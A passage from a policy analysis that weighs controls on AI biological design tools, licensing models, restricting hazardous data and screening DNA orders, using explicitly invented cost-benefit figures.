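| Verifiability | Poor for downloaded models, better for DNA suppliers | Good |
| Foreign availability | Many open tools | Unimportant, since the harm occurs where people use the system |
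| Value of wide use | High, though few people need to design human viruses | Very high |
| Can a release be undone? | Not if the weights are public | Usually |

A pathogen designed with an AI model has to be made before it can infect anyone, and most people would have to order the DNA to make one. Screening DNA orders therefore applies whether the design came from an open tool, a foreign tool or a general-purpose chatbot, whereas a license for one model covers only that model.

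Applying the decision rule to invented figures makes the comparison clearer. Suppose that the expected harm from misuse of biological design tools is $1 billion a year.

| Control | Share of harm averted | Value of harm averted | Yearly cost, including lost research |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for every biological design model | 5% | $50 million | $200 million |
| Restricted access to the most hazardous new data | 10% | $100 million | $20 million |
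| Screening of all DNA orders | 40% | $400 million | $100 million |

The broad license fails because good substitutes are already public and thousands of harmless projects would need to apply. It would have to avert more than 20 percent of the harm to be worthwhile. The other two controls pass. A government could use both, but their benefits would overlap because both would sometimes stop the same person.

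Better design models will make DNA screening less reliable, because similarity to known sequences is weaker evidence when a design is novel, as *From prompts to genomes* notes. Signed records from design tools, like those *BioFirewall* creates, could help suppliers decide which unfamiliar orders to examine. Suppliers would also need software that predicts what a sequence does, to screen designs from tools that create no record.

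A license for a biological model would be justified in a narrower case. Suppose a developer had trained a model on restricted pathogen data, and controlled tests showed that it could help design a more dangerous virus in ways that no public tool could. A specific license could require the developer to keep the weights secure and admit only vetted users, as the Select Agent Program does for the pathogens themselves. If this cost $20 million a year, the license would need to avert only 2 percent of the harm to justify its cost. As with any open-weight model, the government would have to require the license before the weights were published.
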